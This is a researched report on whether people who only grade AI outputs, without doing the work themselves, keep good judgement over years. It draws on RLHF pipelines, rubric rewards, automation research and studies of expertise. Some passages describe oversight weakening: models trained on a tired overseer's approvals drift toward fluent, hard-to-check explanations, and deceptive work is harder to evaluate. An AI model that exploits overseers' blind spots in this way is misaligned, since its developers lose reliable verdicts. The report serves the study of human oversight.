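# Can raters who never perform a task keep judging it well over years?

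## What raters do in AI training and what decay would mean

Companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, train and test them partly on human judgement. A model first learns to predict what comes next in an enormous body of text. That alone doesn't make it answer questions well or write the program a client asked for, so developers pay people to look at its outputs and mark the good ones. In this report, *rater* means anyone paid to judge AI outputs by scoring, comparing or correcting them, including people called labelers, annotators, AI trainers, data workers or expert graders.

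Some raters also perform the task they judge, which means they produce such work themselves, such as code, proofs or translations. Judge-only raters have stopped performing the task or never learned it. Raters' verdicts affect what a model learns and what its makers believe about it, so it matters whether people can keep judging well for years without doing the work. No known study has followed judge-only AI raters for that long. The evidence comes from related occupations, and how far it applies to AI raters depends on what they do and who they are.

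A programmer might leave a software job in 2023, join a data company, and spend the next three years grading code that AI models write, without writing any themselves. In the third year, would they still catch the kinds of bugs they caught in the first?

### From the rater's screen to the model

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes every step in how ratings were used to train InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model that is now long obsolete.

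The programmer sees a request, say for a function that reads dates out of a file, and several answers from the model. They score each answer from 1 to 7, tick boxes for questions such as whether it follows the instruction or contains made-up information, and then rank the answers from best to worst. InstructGPT's labelers ranked four to nine answers at a time, which yields between six and 36 pairwise comparisons.

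Those comparisons train a second model, the reward model, which takes a request and an answer and returns a single number. For each pair, training reduces the quantity

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big)$$

where *x* is the request, *y_w* the answer the rater preferred, *y_l* the other answer, *r* the reward model's number, and σ a function that turns the gap between the two numbers into a probability. A gap of 1 corresponds to a 73 percent chance that a rater would prefer the first answer, a gap of 2 to 88 percent. Each comparison the programmer makes pushes a gap one way or the other.

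After that, the rater is no longer involved. The language model generates answers to new requests (about 31,000 prompts in InstructGPT's case, with no human labels), the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm adjusts the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. A penalty keeps the language model from moving too far from its starting point.

Suppose one of the four answers is tidy and well commented but silently skips the last line of the file, while another is ugly but correct. A programmer who no longer spots the skipped line may rank the ugly answer last when it belonged first, which reverses three of the six comparisons. The reward model then learns a slight tendency to score neat code with that fault above clumsy code without it, and the language model is trained to satisfy that preference on requests the programmer never sees.

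One rater among many has little influence. Ouyang and colleagues trained reward models on ratings from four fifths of their labelers and tested them on the rest. The models predicted the unseen labelers' preferences 69.6 percent of the time, against 72.4 percent for the labelers they had trained on, so reward models evidently pick up mostly what raters have in common. One person's odd mistakes therefore tend to average out. Decay is more worrying, because if a whole group of raters stops noticing the same kind of bug, buying more ratings from that group won't help.

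Raters also correct answers as well as comparing them, as Oxford Economics' *The Economic Impact of the Data Annotation Industry* (2025) notes in its account of how annotators handle competing responses. A developer can train a model to imitate the corrected text, including any faults the rater missed. Correcting is also closer to performing the task than ranking is, because the rater has to write the correction.

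Many newer training methods use a rubric, a list of weighted criteria. In *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026), specialists grade a fixed amount of material once. The researchers turn those grades into named criteria and check that the resulting scores reproduce the specialists' ranking. A language model then applies the rubric throughout training, giving 0, 1 or 2 on each of four criteria, and the weighted total is the reward. Under such a scheme, our programmer's opinion about error handling, given in one week of the first year, could still raise or lower the reward long after the programmer had left.

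A rubric, including its gaps, stays the same until someone revises it. Ahmad Al-Dahle, Airbnb's chief technology officer, complained in VentureBeat that a rubric covers only what its writer knew to look for and may leave out an expert's sense that something is off. So decay matters here mainly when someone writes or revises the criteria. The writer may be a language model, as in *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), where a model drafted 7 to 20 criteria per question from a reference answer, with labels ranging from "essential" to "pitfall". *ConRub-Med* (2026) describes HealthBench, a medical test for which physicians wrote the criteria for each prompt, and cites a comparison that found a persistent gap between expert-written and model-written rubrics.

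People judge AI work in testing as well as in training, and a single judgement in testing can take a long time. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) tested models from OpenAI and other companies on real work from 44 occupations. The tasks took professionals seven hours on average. Graders from the relevant occupation saw the request, the reference files and two or more unlabeled pieces of finished work, then ranked the work and wrote out their reasons. One comparison took over an hour. Two graders agreed about 71 percent of the time.

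Because expert hours are so expensive, some evaluators let a model do most of the grading and use people to correct it. *EnterpriseVal* (2026) proposes this for companies choosing AI tools. A model judge scores all the outputs, practitioners score a small random subset, and the estimate is

$$\hat{\theta} = \bar{f}_{\text{all}} - \big(\bar{f}_{\text{subset}} - \bar{h}_{\text{subset}}\big)$$

where *f* with a bar is the model judge's average score, over all the outputs or over the subset, and *h* with a bar is the practitioners' average over the subset.

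Suppose the model judge averages 0.80 over 500 outputs, and practitioners score 40 of those outputs 0.10 lower on average than the judge does. The corrected estimate is 0.70. If years later the same practitioners missed half the flaws they used to mark down, the correction would shrink to 0.05, and the estimate would rise to 0.75 even though the system had not changed. The protocol specifies at least two graders per task and a minimum level of agreement between them, but two graders who have stopped noticing the same flaws can still agree.

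### Who performs the task and who only grades

For InstructGPT, about 40 contractors both wrote example answers for the system to imitate and ranked its outputs. The screening test covered both skills. OpenAI looked for roughly 75 percent agreement with its researchers' rankings and an average score of 6 out of 7 on answers that candidates wrote to sensitive prompts. A second group, which skipped the screening and produced no training data, only evaluated outputs. Its members agreed with one another 77.3 percent of the time, compared with 72.6 percent for the group that also wrote. This doesn't show that raters can judge well without doing the task, because agreement doesn't establish correctness, most of the requests were everyday ones, and nobody measured either group again years later.

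Anthropic, by contrast, chose annotators in 2022 mainly for the sophistication and variety of their conversations with the model and did not filter them by how well their labels agreed, according to *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026). Its more recent disclosures give little detail. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of developers' disclosures about annotators, reports that Anthropic's statements for Claude 3 and Claude 4 mention several outside platforms that engage the workers, and tasks such as choosing preferred outputs, scoring outputs against criteria and probing for vulnerabilities. The quoted passage does not give the workers' length of service.

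OpenAI required the experts who worked on GDPval to have at least four years' experience in their occupation, and they averaged fourteen. They also had to pass an interview, a background check, a training course and a quiz, and fewer than one applicant in ten got to contribute tasks. The best task writers went on to review other people's tasks. Patwardhan and colleagues brought in additional experts for the grading, so some people in the project had just produced a piece of work themselves, while others only judged. The entry criteria covered years of experience and promotions, which don't establish when a grader last did the job.

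Other studies have the same gap. In *Precision Proactivity* (2025), a study of AI-assisted financial work, valuation experts hired through the freelance site Upwork graded reports on 101 subtasks and were paid by the report. They had a median of 18 years' experience, but that doesn't show whether any of them had built a valuation that year. By contrast, the annotators of *RideWay* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that use software tools, were full-time interns and employees aged 18 to 35 whose jobs included annotation.

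A rater can also move from writing to pure grading within days. *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), 凤凰网's Chinese version of a feature on data workers by the journalist Josh Dzieza, follows Katya, a former reporter and content marketer whose work had gone to ChatGPT. Mercor, a company that recruits professionals to produce training data, put Katya on a project where several hundred people wrote sample requests, ideal answers and detailed criteria, spending several hours on each task. Other workers reviewed the results. The project stopped two days after Katya started. Katya's next job was grading chatbot conversations by other people, many of whom seemed to be practising English.

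Specialist work is the exception among data workers. A researcher who interviewed data workers for the ADM+S Centre, an Australian research centre, found that most of them did general tasks such as drawing boxes around objects in images. Few of these workers' tasks involved a professional skill that they could lose by grading.

### How long raters stay

Neither the laboratories' papers discussed above nor Mercor's public claims give figures for how long raters stay. Mercor advertises about 30,000 professionals a week, which is compatible with almost any rate of turnover.

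*Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a survey by AWU-CWA, a union of Alphabet workers, and the advocacy group TechEquity, provides the best available figures on tenure. It covered 160 US data workers between April and July 2025. Their median time with their current employer was one year, and only 21 percent had passed three years. The organisers recruited through social media and worker networks, so the sample may not be typical. These figures also cover only time so far with one employer. A person who stopped programming in 2023 and has since worked for four data companies would report a tenure of a few months despite having gone three years without practice. Time without practice is the figure that matters for decay, and nobody publishes it.

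Other sources suggest that long careers in expert rating are still rare, if only because the occupation is young. Cunningham (2026), in *Teaching AI to think*, reports from the hiring platform Deel that more than 70,000 people worked as AI trainers at over 600 organisations by the end of 2025, in a role that barely existed two years earlier. In the passage that Longreads reprints, Dzieza expects gigs to stay short because each lasts only until machines can imitate the skill it requires.

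For a December 2025 report, Oxford Economics surveyed 914 US annotators on Outlier, a platform owned by the data company Scale AI. The report's main text covers hours and motives in detail but not tenure. More than half of respondents put in under 20 hours a week. About half had another job or their own business and rated on the side.

The people who have rated longest may therefore not be the experts whose decay would worry a laboratory most. The union survey's respondents earned a median of $15 an hour, and many rated search results or checked facts. The published figures don't show whether the survey's 21 percent includes any former programmers. Programmers like our example, with three unbroken years of grading, are plausible but probably unusual in 2026. They will become more common if specialist rating lasts.

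### Three people behind one question

"Raters who never perform the task" runs together people with quite different things to lose.

The programmer in the example is a former practitioner. Futurism, drawing on the *Wall Street Journal*, mentions a real case, Peter Valdes-Dapena, a motoring journalist who lost a job in 2024 and now critiques AI-written articles. Such people begin with a full set of skills, but they can forget them, or the field can change after they leave. A programmer might remember everything they knew in 2023 and still approve a call to a library function that has since become unsafe.

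Other raters never learned the task. Those who never wrote code can still lose what they picked up from instructions and feedback while rating, but they have no coding ability to lose through disuse, and their starting point may be low. In the union survey, only 13 percent said they always had adequate training for their assigned tasks. AWU-CWA and TechEquity also report that Google used to encourage raters to skip specialised answers they lacked the expertise to judge, but from late 2024 encouraged them to rate the parts they understood. If such a rater judges poorly in the third year, they may have judged no better in the first month. Al-Dahle fears that this group will grow, because the junior jobs in which people used to acquire judgement were among the first that companies automated.

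Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) lists full-time workers with off-hours side gigs among the people training current models, along with laid-off professionals, underemployed writers and new graduates. A programmer who grades code in the evenings gets practice from the day job. But Oxford Economics doesn't match respondents' jobs to what they rate. Language and creative writing were the most common domains on Outlier, while the employed respondents worked in fields ranging from education to finance. A teacher who grades short stories doesn't practise writing fiction at work. A programmer whose employer has handed most of the coding to AI may not get much practice either.

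Judging is itself a skill, and raters in any group can be new to it. All 28 graders in *How Consistent Are Humans When Grading Programming Assignments?* (2024) could program, and 25 had more than five years' programming experience, but 21 had never graded before. Someone who stops coding and starts rating may get better at the routines of grading while getting worse at spotting what is wrong with the code. These changes could cancel each other out for a year or so.

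### Decay and the things that resemble it

Decay is a loss over time in the ability to tell good work from bad, whatever the cause. If a programmer who has stopped coding gets worse at rating code, the cause could be lack of practice, boredom, illness or a change in the programming language. To attribute the decline to lack of practice, one would want to compare the programmer with similar raters who kept coding.

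A change in strictness can look like decay. Suppose the programmer reviews 100 faulty programs and 100 sound ones in the first year, and rejects 80 of the faulty and 10 of the sound. By the third year, the programmer rejects 65 of 100 faulty programs. If the programmer now rejects only 4 of 100 sound ones, they have become more lenient but can tell the two apart as well as before. If they still reject 10, they have lost some of that ability. The share of faults caught is 65 percent in both cases, so psychologists use a measure called d′ (d-prime), which combines that share with the share of sound programs wrongly rejected, known as false alarms.

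A rater's strictness can change quickly and for trivial reasons. The student graders in *Developing Consistency Among Undergraduate Graders Scoring Open-Ended Statistics Tasks* (2024) felt that they marked more strictly once they had a rubric, and average scores on two of the questions appear to have fallen. That is no reason to think their grasp of statistics had changed between exercises.

Tiredness lowers accuracy within a session, but the effect passes with rest. Raters often have reason to be tired. Almost Social (2026) quotes an extract from Dzieza's feature in which workers waiting for an evening batch of tasks trade tips on staying awake. Time limits can also lower accuracy. One former Outlier worker told the union's researchers that they had five minutes to read an essay-length text, grade it and write feedback. A programmer who moves from a project with generous time limits to one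 with tight limits will miss more bugs that same day, even though they know as much about code as before.

Deference to the AI is also a separate problem. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) distinguishes a reviewer who defers to an automated aid from one whose competence has deteriorated, and both from an expert who hasn't kept up with the situation at hand. If the programmer accepts an AI critique that wrongly declares the code correct, the error may come from trust in the critique or from lost competence. A score earned with the critique in view can't separate the two, but asking the programmer to judge the code without it would help.

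Raters can seem to lose skill when the work has only become harder to judge, and this is the hardest explanation to rule out. As models improve, their remaining mistakes get harder to see. In GDPval, graders agreed with one another most when they judged the less capable models, whose work was easier to tell from a professional's. A programmer who was just as good at finding bugs in 2026 as in 2023 would therefore probably catch a smaller share of them, and would seem to be getting worse on a data company's dashboard.

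## Three answers and where they part

Some writers on AI oversight would expect our programmer to have got worse by the third year of grading, because people lose skills they don't use. Others treat judging as a separate skill, which the programmer keeps up by judging. A third possible answer is that the question hardly matters, since a company can hire a new programmer, or give the current one automatic tests and an AI assistant that points out bugs.

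These arguments are mostly about chemical plants, gravitational-wave physicists, software engineers and household goods, not paid raters, so each needs some adapting before it applies to someone who grades code for a living.

### Judgement fades without practice

The classic version of this argument comes from industrial control rooms. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) considered plants where a computer runs the process while a human operator watches, ready to take over when something goes wrong.

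Bainbridge argues that operators need practice to keep their skill. An experienced operator can shift a process to a new level in a few well-timed actions, whereas a beginner overshoots and the output swings around the target. That timing deteriorates without use, so a formerly experienced operator who has only been watching "may now be an inexperienced one". Knowledge fades too, because people recall efficiently what they use often. Bainbridge's example is a school subject that readers once passed an exam in and have ignored since. The knowledge needed to handle an unfamiliar fault develops only through use and feedback on whether it worked, and someone who only watches gets little of either. Yet operators have to step in when the process goes wrong, which is when they need more skill than usual.

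Bainbridge also reported a concern that the automated plants of the time depended on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that later operators wouldn't have those skills. Similarly, if former programmers grade well in their first year at a data company, managers may conclude that graders don't need to program, when the graders are relying on what they learned in their old jobs and gradually losing it.

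Raters never take the controls, so the loss of timing is irrelevant to them. The point about recall is more worrying. To notice that a date-reading function mishandles time zones, a programmer has to think of time zones, and one who last lost an afternoon to that bug three years ago may not. But hunting for bugs all day also keeps a rater thinking about them. Bainbridge similarly noted that where alarms go off often, operators get plenty of experience of thinking about the process and controlling it. A programmer grading a weak model that gets half its answers wrong is in roughly that position. As the models improve, faults become rarer and the programmer gets less practice at finding them, even when working the same number of hours.

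*Ironies of Automation* makes another argument, which people often confuse with the one about lost skill. If a company installs a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, the operator can't check those decisions step by step and can only judge whether they look acceptable. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task", and it would be just as impossible for an operator in perfect practice. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* mixes the two arguments. It cites GPQA, a set of doctoral-level science questions on which experts with PhDs get about 65 percent right and the leading model of 2026 about 94 percent. Daily laboratory practice wouldn't close that gap for a chemist. The article's other example is about practice. A lawyer who spends two years reviewing AI-drafted contracts without drafting any may at some point lose the ability to notice that a necessary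 clause is missing. That sounds plausible, but the article has no data on whether or when this happens.

Engineers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, have described a similar position. Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025 and interviewed 53 of them. On average, they reported using Claude in 59 percent of their daily work, up from 28 percent a year earlier. More than half said they could fully delegate no more than a fifth of their work, so they spent a lot of time checking. One estimated that at least 70 percent of the job had shifted to reviewing and revising code. Supervising Claude requires coding skills that people may lose by relying on it too much, a difficulty Anthropic calls the "paradox of supervision."

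One interviewee described how this might happen. An engineer who tracks down a hard bug alone reads a lot of documentation and code that turns out to be irrelevant, but gains a sense of how the whole system works. With Claude, the engineer gets straight to the bug and never gains that sense. This may be a bigger problem for raters than forgetting, because even someone with a perfect memory would lack everything that working programmers learned by accident between 2023 and 2026. Such knowledge can matter a great deal in review. A security engineer recalled Claude proposing a solution that was "really smart in the dangerous way", which only an experienced person would have recognised as a problem.

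Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much they were losing. One engineer was sure their skills were declining but expected them to return if needed. Another had lost only minor abilities, such as making charts. A third thought people who talked of getting rusty were assuming that coding would go back to the way it used to be, and didn't believe it would. The survey can't show which of them was right, because Anthropic asked people about their skills but didn't test them. The responses weren't anonymous, and people with strong opinions may have been more likely to reply. Most of these engineers were also still building software every day with Claude's help, so they weren't judge-only raters.

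Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) make the bluntest claim, that "oversight degrades the overseer", in their position paper *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*. They argue that people who supervise AI agents, which are systems that carry out many steps of a task on their own, have fewer occasions to look for evidence, consider other views and doubt what they are told, and so get worse at all three. They also describe a danger that Bainbridge's operators never faced, because a chemical plant doesn't change when its operator becomes careless. Developers may use people's approvals to train the agent further. A tired or out-of-touch overseer approves any explanation that reads fluently. Training on those approvals favours confident, skimmable explanations, which are harder to scrutinise, so the next round of approvals is worse. The paper presents this loop as a possibility and reports no case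 of it.

Mitchell and colleagues also answer the objection that people will simply adapt, as they did to search engines. They argue that someone using a search engine only has to evaluate a result, whereas someone supervising an agent has to follow a plan as it unfolds and authorise each action. This is a reasonable reply about agents, but it gives less cause for worry about raters, because grading a finished answer is much more like evaluating a search result. Much of the evidence they review also comes from people who used AI to do their own work, and it doesn't cleanly separate lost skill from tiredness or deference.

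Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero of Google DeepMind warn in *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) of a future in which people can delegate a task but can't accurately judge the result. They extend the worry to people who have never had the skill. Juniors in many fields become experts by doing narrow tasks over and over, and organisations are most likely to hand those tasks to AI first.

The argument starts from the premise that a rater has to know how this kind of work goes wrong to spot its faults, and that people acquire this knowledge, and keep it fresh, by doing the work and seeing what breaks. It implies that a judge-only rater's judgement will fade, because the rater doesn't do the work and grading other people's work, or a machine's, is no substitute. Most people would accept the other premises in some form, but the claim that grading is no substitute is much more doubtful, and none of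 these authors tested it.

### Judging as a skill of its own

Many people seem to be good judges of work they can't do. Harry Collins, a sociologist, has spent more than 40 years among the physicists who study gravitational waves, and for a decade from the mid-1990s he went to most of their conferences. He never built apparatus or did calculations for them. Yet by the late 1990s he was arguing with them about technical matters, including with the director of a major detector project, who he said didn't understand the noise in his instruments well enough to build the next ones.

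Collins called what he had acquired "interactional expertise." Collins and Evans (2015), in *Expertise Revisited I*, explain it by separating a field's practice from its talk. A community needs both, since there would be no tennis talk if nobody played tennis. But they argue that one person can pick up the community's understanding from the talk alone, and that this understanding can be as good as a practitioner's for technical judgements, though it won't enable that person to play tennis.

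According to Collins (2016), in *Studies of Expertise and Experience*, science already depends on people who judge work they don't do. Managers of large projects choose between technologies without doing the day-to-day technical work. Peer reviewers have rarely practised the exact techniques they review. Each physicist masters one or two specialties and understands the rest of the field through conversation. Sports coaches and theatre critics are more familiar but weaker examples, because a coach may have played the sport and nobody can count the good plays that a critic wrongly panned.

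Collins tested his own expertise. A gravitational-wave physicist wrote seven technical questions that involved no mathematics and sent them to Collins and to another physicist in the field. Nine more physicists read both sets of answers, knowing that one set came from Collins, and tried to say which. Seven couldn't tell, and the other two picked Collins as the physicist. In a related experiment, blind people tried to pass as sighted in conversation, and sighted people tried to pass as blind. The blind succeeded 86 percent of the time and the sighted 13 percent, presumably because the blind had listened to sighted people all their lives, while few of the sighted had spent much time listening to blind people. *Experiments with interactional expertise* likewise reports that only people thoroughly fluent in a group's language were indistinguishable from its practitioners in conversation.

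This suggests that raters could keep judging well for years. Rating consists of reading, comparing and giving reasons, and people can learn to do those things without performing the task. Like any skill, judging stays sharp if people practice it and find out when they were wrong, and raters get more practice than almost anyone. A programmer who used to review a few pieces of code a week while also writing code now reviews dozens as a rater, so with decent feedback they might be better at it in the third year than in the first.

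Collins's experiment showed that he could talk like a physicist, but not that he could find a wrong sign halfway through a physicist's derivation. The experiment couldn't test that because it banned mathematics. His account of funding committees has the same gap. He observes that committee members listen to people report the outcomes of calculations and don't calculate anything in the meeting. Somebody else has already done the calculations. A rater who grades proofs has nobody else to rely on and must go through the steps. Interactional expertise therefore looks like a better qualification for rating research plans or explanations than for rating proofs or code.

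Collins and Evans themselves suggest that a person's grasp of a field's language would atrophy or become distorted without regular contact with people who practise in the field, though they add that the idea still needs testing. Collins went to conferences and constantly emailed friends in physics. A rater on a data platform may have only a guidelines document and a queue of model outputs. Those outputs read much like practitioners' talk because the model learned from it, but they can be out of date or confidently wrong about what practitioners now think. Raters who read little else for three years could pick up the same errors. If so, they lack contact with practitioners, and an hour a week talking with working programmers might help them as much as an hour of programming.

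Collins and Evans also discuss work by Rodrigo Ribeiro, who found that people more deeply immersed in practical work tend to understand it better. They reply that these people also hear more talk about the work, so the finding doesn't show that the practical work itself makes the difference. This objection is fair, and it makes the question harder for every side to settle. If raters with programming jobs outperform raters without them, the advantage could come from writing code every day or from talking with colleagues who do.

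Bainbridge's account and the view that judging is a separate skill both depend on raters getting feedback. But raters' rankings are sent off to train a reward model. A programmer can grade code for three years without being corrected unless someone later points out mistakes, such as a top-ranked function that dropped the last line of the file. Data companies can more easily tell raters how often they agree with one another, but this teaches them to agree, which is useful only when the other raters are right.

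### Whether checking is easier than producing

A different reason for optimism is that judging work may be easier than doing it. Jan Leike defended this claim in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022), as part of OpenAI's strategy for keeping AI systems in line with human intentions. If the claim holds, he argued, people can let AI systems do difficult research and spend their own time evaluating it.

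Leike's examples range from mathematics to shopping. Some logic puzzles take a computer an enormous time to solve, but it can check a proposed solution almost at once. Spectators can see who is winning a football match without being able to play, and customers compare phones they couldn't build. Employers assess their staff in far less time than the staff spend working. Reviewing research papers is the example closest to expert rating. A paper for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, might take over 1,000 hours to write, and its reviewers together spend perhaps 12 hours on it. Yet when the conference sent the same papers to two committees, the committees agreed on whether to accept a paper 77 percent of the time, which Leike considers "incredibly high" given how little time the reviewers spent.

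Agreement on 77 percent of papers reflects some discernment, but not much. If each committee had accepted a quarter of the papers by drawing lots, they would have agreed on 62.5 percent (both accepting about 6 percent and both rejecting about 56 percent). NeurIPS reviewers also tend to be researchers who write such papers themselves. Their record may show that practitioners can check work faster than they can produce it, but it can't show what would happen to their reviews if they gave up research.

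Leike acknowledged exceptions. It's easier to sign your name than to tell whether a squiggle is your signature. Work designed to deceive is harder to evaluate than honest work. If a reviewer isn't allowed to run code because it might do damage, rewriting it from scratch could be easier than finding a flaw hidden in it. Leike also argues that people with AI help have the advantage over AI systems that are "similarly smart". In Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*, Leike says alignment work is still "on easy mode" because the models aren't really superhuman yet. But in some subjects they already outperform the experts who might grade them, as the GPQA scores show.

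John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, thinks the principle is wrong for most of the things people buy or delegate. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), he contrasts this opinion with the view that checking is generally easy, which he attributes, as a best guess, to Paul Christiano, one of the originators of training on human feedback. Wentworth uses household objects as examples, including a keyboard, a refrigerator and flip-flops. He argues that in-depth research on any one of them will usually reveal defects that the buyer never noticed and would have paid to remove. Since buyers don't notice, manufacturers have no reason to fix them. When people hand over work they don't understand, he writes, "the delegator's incompetence is a major bottleneck".

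Wentworth relies mostly on intuition and examples of household goods. A commenter on the essay reported the opposite experience. When they looked into popular products, they found clever features they hadn't known about. Still, the incentive Wentworth describes exists in AI training, which doesn't penalize a language model for a type of bug that raters overlook.

The analogy with logic puzzles also has a weakness. Such puzzles come from NP, a class of problems defined by having solutions that a computer can check quickly, so checking them is easy by definition. In other tasks, checking can be harder than producing, because an author can stay within what they understand but a checker has to handle whatever is submitted. For example, any beginner can write a program that eventually stops, but no general method can tell, for every possible program, whether it will stop.

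In code review, a reviewer who can't follow something asks the author to simplify it. A rater can do nearly the same by giving a confusing answer a low score. That makes confident mistakes more dangerous than confusion. A programmer who knows their knowledge of a library is three years old will look things up or skip the item, but one who doesn't know the library has changed will approve the answer.

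None of this quite settles what happens to a rater who only judges, because Leike and Wentworth are arguing about effort, and the question for raters is where the ability to judge comes from. Checking might take a hundredth of the time that producing takes and still require the same knowledge. A surgeon can spot a colleague's slip in a second, perhaps only because the surgeon operates every week. But Wentworth could be right about refrigerators even if good judges don't need to make them. A retired refrigeration engineer would probably choose a better one than most of us.

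The dispute suggests that how much raters' judgment declines should depend on the task. A rater needs little expertise to notice obvious faults, such as a program that crashes or an answer that doesn't match a known result, and so has little expertise to lose. How raters learned to judge the work, and whether they still remember what they learned, matters much more when they have to know what to look for.

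### Replacing and supporting the raters

Even if raters do decline, a developer might not be concerned, because it needs accurate verdicts overall and doesn't need any particular person to keep judging well for a decade. It can replace people whose judgement has worsened. It can also move much of the judging into rubrics, automatic tests and AI critics, which don't decline in this way. On this view, the decline is a staffing cost, like the cost of training people who then leave.

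Short stays help this case, because a programmer who rates for a year between jobs has little time to lose skill, at least if they then go back to programming and not to another data company.

Executable tests help more. A test that feeds the date-reading function a file and counts the lines that come back will reveal the missing last line, even if the programmer is rusty. Tomašev and colleagues want organisations to divide work, before handing it out, into pieces small enough for someone or something to verify. When the person delegating lacks the expertise to check a piece, they can turn to a third party, such as an auditing agent, a certified expert or a panel. An expert panel still has the original problem, though, because its members have to stay competent too.

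Somebody also has to decide what to test. If whoever wrote the tests didn't think of time zones, a function that gets them wrong will pass. Yet in research that Mitchell and colleagues cite, experienced programmers overseeing AI coding agents tended to assume that code was correct once it passed its tests. Many kinds of work, such as legal strategies and obituaries, have no such tests because they can't be run like code.

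For work like that, AI critics may be the most promising support. A critic is a model that reads an answer and points out what is wrong with it. Leike reports an OpenAI experiment in which critiques helped people find 50 percent more flaws than they did unassisted. The size of the effect surprised him, because the model wasn't superhuman and the task wasn't hard for people, and he wondered whether the labelers had not been careful enough. Critiques should help, because confirming a flaw that someone has pointed out is usually easier than discovering it. If a critic had half the effect on code that OpenAI measured in its experiment, the programmer who caught 80 of 100 faulty programs in the first year and 65 in the third would be back up to about 81.

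It might not, and the count of faults found leaves out critics' objections to sound work and the flaws they miss. The programmer has to know enough to overrule a mistaken objection. An alert rater keeps looking for missed flaws after reading a critique. But in reply to the argument that better tools will solve the problem, Mitchell and colleagues point out that people seldom go through an AI's explanations in detail and tend to anchor on them. If a critique mentions two trivial bugs and omits the serious one, the rater may well fix the two and approve the rest.

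Rubrics preserve an expert's judgement in writing. The main objection, which Ahmad Al-Dahle of Airbnb makes in a VentureBeat essay, is that people can write down only the part of their judgement that they can articulate. Al-Dahle adds that professional work keeps changing. DeepMind's AlphaZero could teach itself Go without human games because the rules never change and every game ends in a clear win or loss. But a legal strategy that worked in 2022 may fail today because the courts have changed their interpretation, and it may take years to find out whether a medical diagnosis was right. So rubrics go out of date, and recognising when they have takes someone with current knowledge of the field.

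Al-Dahle's argument would be stronger if it indicated how much judgement is impossible to write down. An expert who senses that something is off might, if questioned, be able to list a dozen specific reasons. Al-Dahle concedes that rubrics reduce the need for human evaluators, and that researchers may yet find a way to do without them. But a developer who relies on written criteria still needs a few people to keep the criteria current, and those people can't all be practitioners who left the field years ago.

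The remaining option is to replace raters, and how many recruits that takes depends on how fast raters decline. If a company needs *N* raters at a time, and each judges well for *T* years after leaving practice, it has to find about *N*/*T* new ones a year. A company with 300 raters needs 100 recruits a year if they judge well for three years, and 300 if they judge well for only one. The developer who dismissed decay therefore still has to know how quickly it happens and be able to tell which raters have declined.

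Recruits may become harder to find. Al-Dahle reports that major technology companies have halved their hiring of new graduates since 2019, and fears that fields such as advanced mathematics could shrink because organisations no longer need people with those skills.

Al-Dahle offers no figures for mathematics, and the fear may be mistaken. Even if it is right, data companies might benefit from the decline at first, because mathematicians who can't find university posts are newly trained experts who need work and could replace tired raters. The shortage would come later, after fewer people had started doctorates. Replacing raters may therefore look easiest just as the supply of future experts is shrinking, and a company that judges by this year's applicants would miss the problem.

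### Four questions of fact

All three positions can be partly right. A rater might lose some judgement through lack of practice, keep most of it by grading, and use a critic to make up for the loss. The size of each effect is an empirical matter, and the disagreement reduces to four questions.

| Question | If judgement fades without practice | If judging is a skill of its own | If the pipeline can compensate |
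|---|---|---|---|
| How fast does unused skill fade? | Within the time that raters spend away from the work, and enough to affect what they notice | The ability to produce the work fades, but the ability to judge it lasts while people keep judging with feedback | At any speed, so long as companies can find replacements or add support in time |
| Does doing the work improve judging? | Yes, and recent practice helps more than old practice | Not much, among people with equal feedback and equal contact with practitioners | Perhaps, but tests, rubrics and critics make up most of the difference |
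| Do long-serving judges decline? | Yes, if they have stopped doing the work | No, unless they are isolated or never learn of their mistakes | Some do, while the group's verdicts stay accurate |
| Does checking a machine's work weaken unaided judgement? | Yes, because the person does less of the thinking | No, if people form their own verdict first and then learn whether it was right | Possibly, but it matters only where the support is missing or mistaken |

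Studies of fading skill are the easiest to misread. Someone who hasn't written code for three years will probably write it more slowly and with more mistakes, and Collins and Evans could accept that. Only a test showing that such people judge code badly would count against their view.

On the second question, comparing raters who still have programming jobs with raters who don't will overstate the benefit of practice, because those with jobs also have colleagues and, quite possibly, more talent. It would be better to have a randomly chosen half of a group of raters write code for some months and see whether they become better judges than the rest.

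Long-serving judges are the closest comparison to our programmer, but those who remain after ten years are a select group. If poor judges quit or lose their jobs, those who remain may look steady even though many others declined before leaving. Many senior professionals also still do the work they judge, so they can't show us what happens to people who have stopped.

The last question is about unaided judgement, meaning judgement made without seeing an AI's answer, flag or critique. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, where doctors have worked with an AI that flags growths and then without it. The result matters most to people who rely on AI critics to make up for the decline in raters' judgement. If working with a critic leaves raters less able to find faults alone, it adds to that decline and makes them less likely to notice when the critic has missed something.

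## How fast unused skills fade and whether watching others slows it

Psychologists have measured the loss of unused skills for more than a century, and some of the earliest tested themselves. One learned to type through five months of daily practice before the First World War, stopped, and tried again after 25 years and after 50, by then over 80 years old. Tatel (2023), in *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay*, concludes from these early experiments that people got worse without practice but relearned faster than they had first learned. If that holds for programming, it may be possible to retrain a rater whose skills have faded instead of replacing them.

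### Three reviews and three answers

*Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention* (Arthur, Bennett and colleagues, 1998) gives the best-known estimate of how fast skills fade. This meta-analysis pools 189 results from 53 articles in which people learned a task, took a test at the end of training and took it again after a period without practice. It measures the drop between the two tests in standard deviations, a unit based on how widely people's scores spread around the average. People retested within a day had lost almost nothing, while those retested after more than a year had lost 1.4 standard deviations. A drop of that size puts the average person below about 92 percent of the group as it was at the end of training. Arthur and colleagues mistakenly describe it as performing at less than 92 percent of the earlier level.

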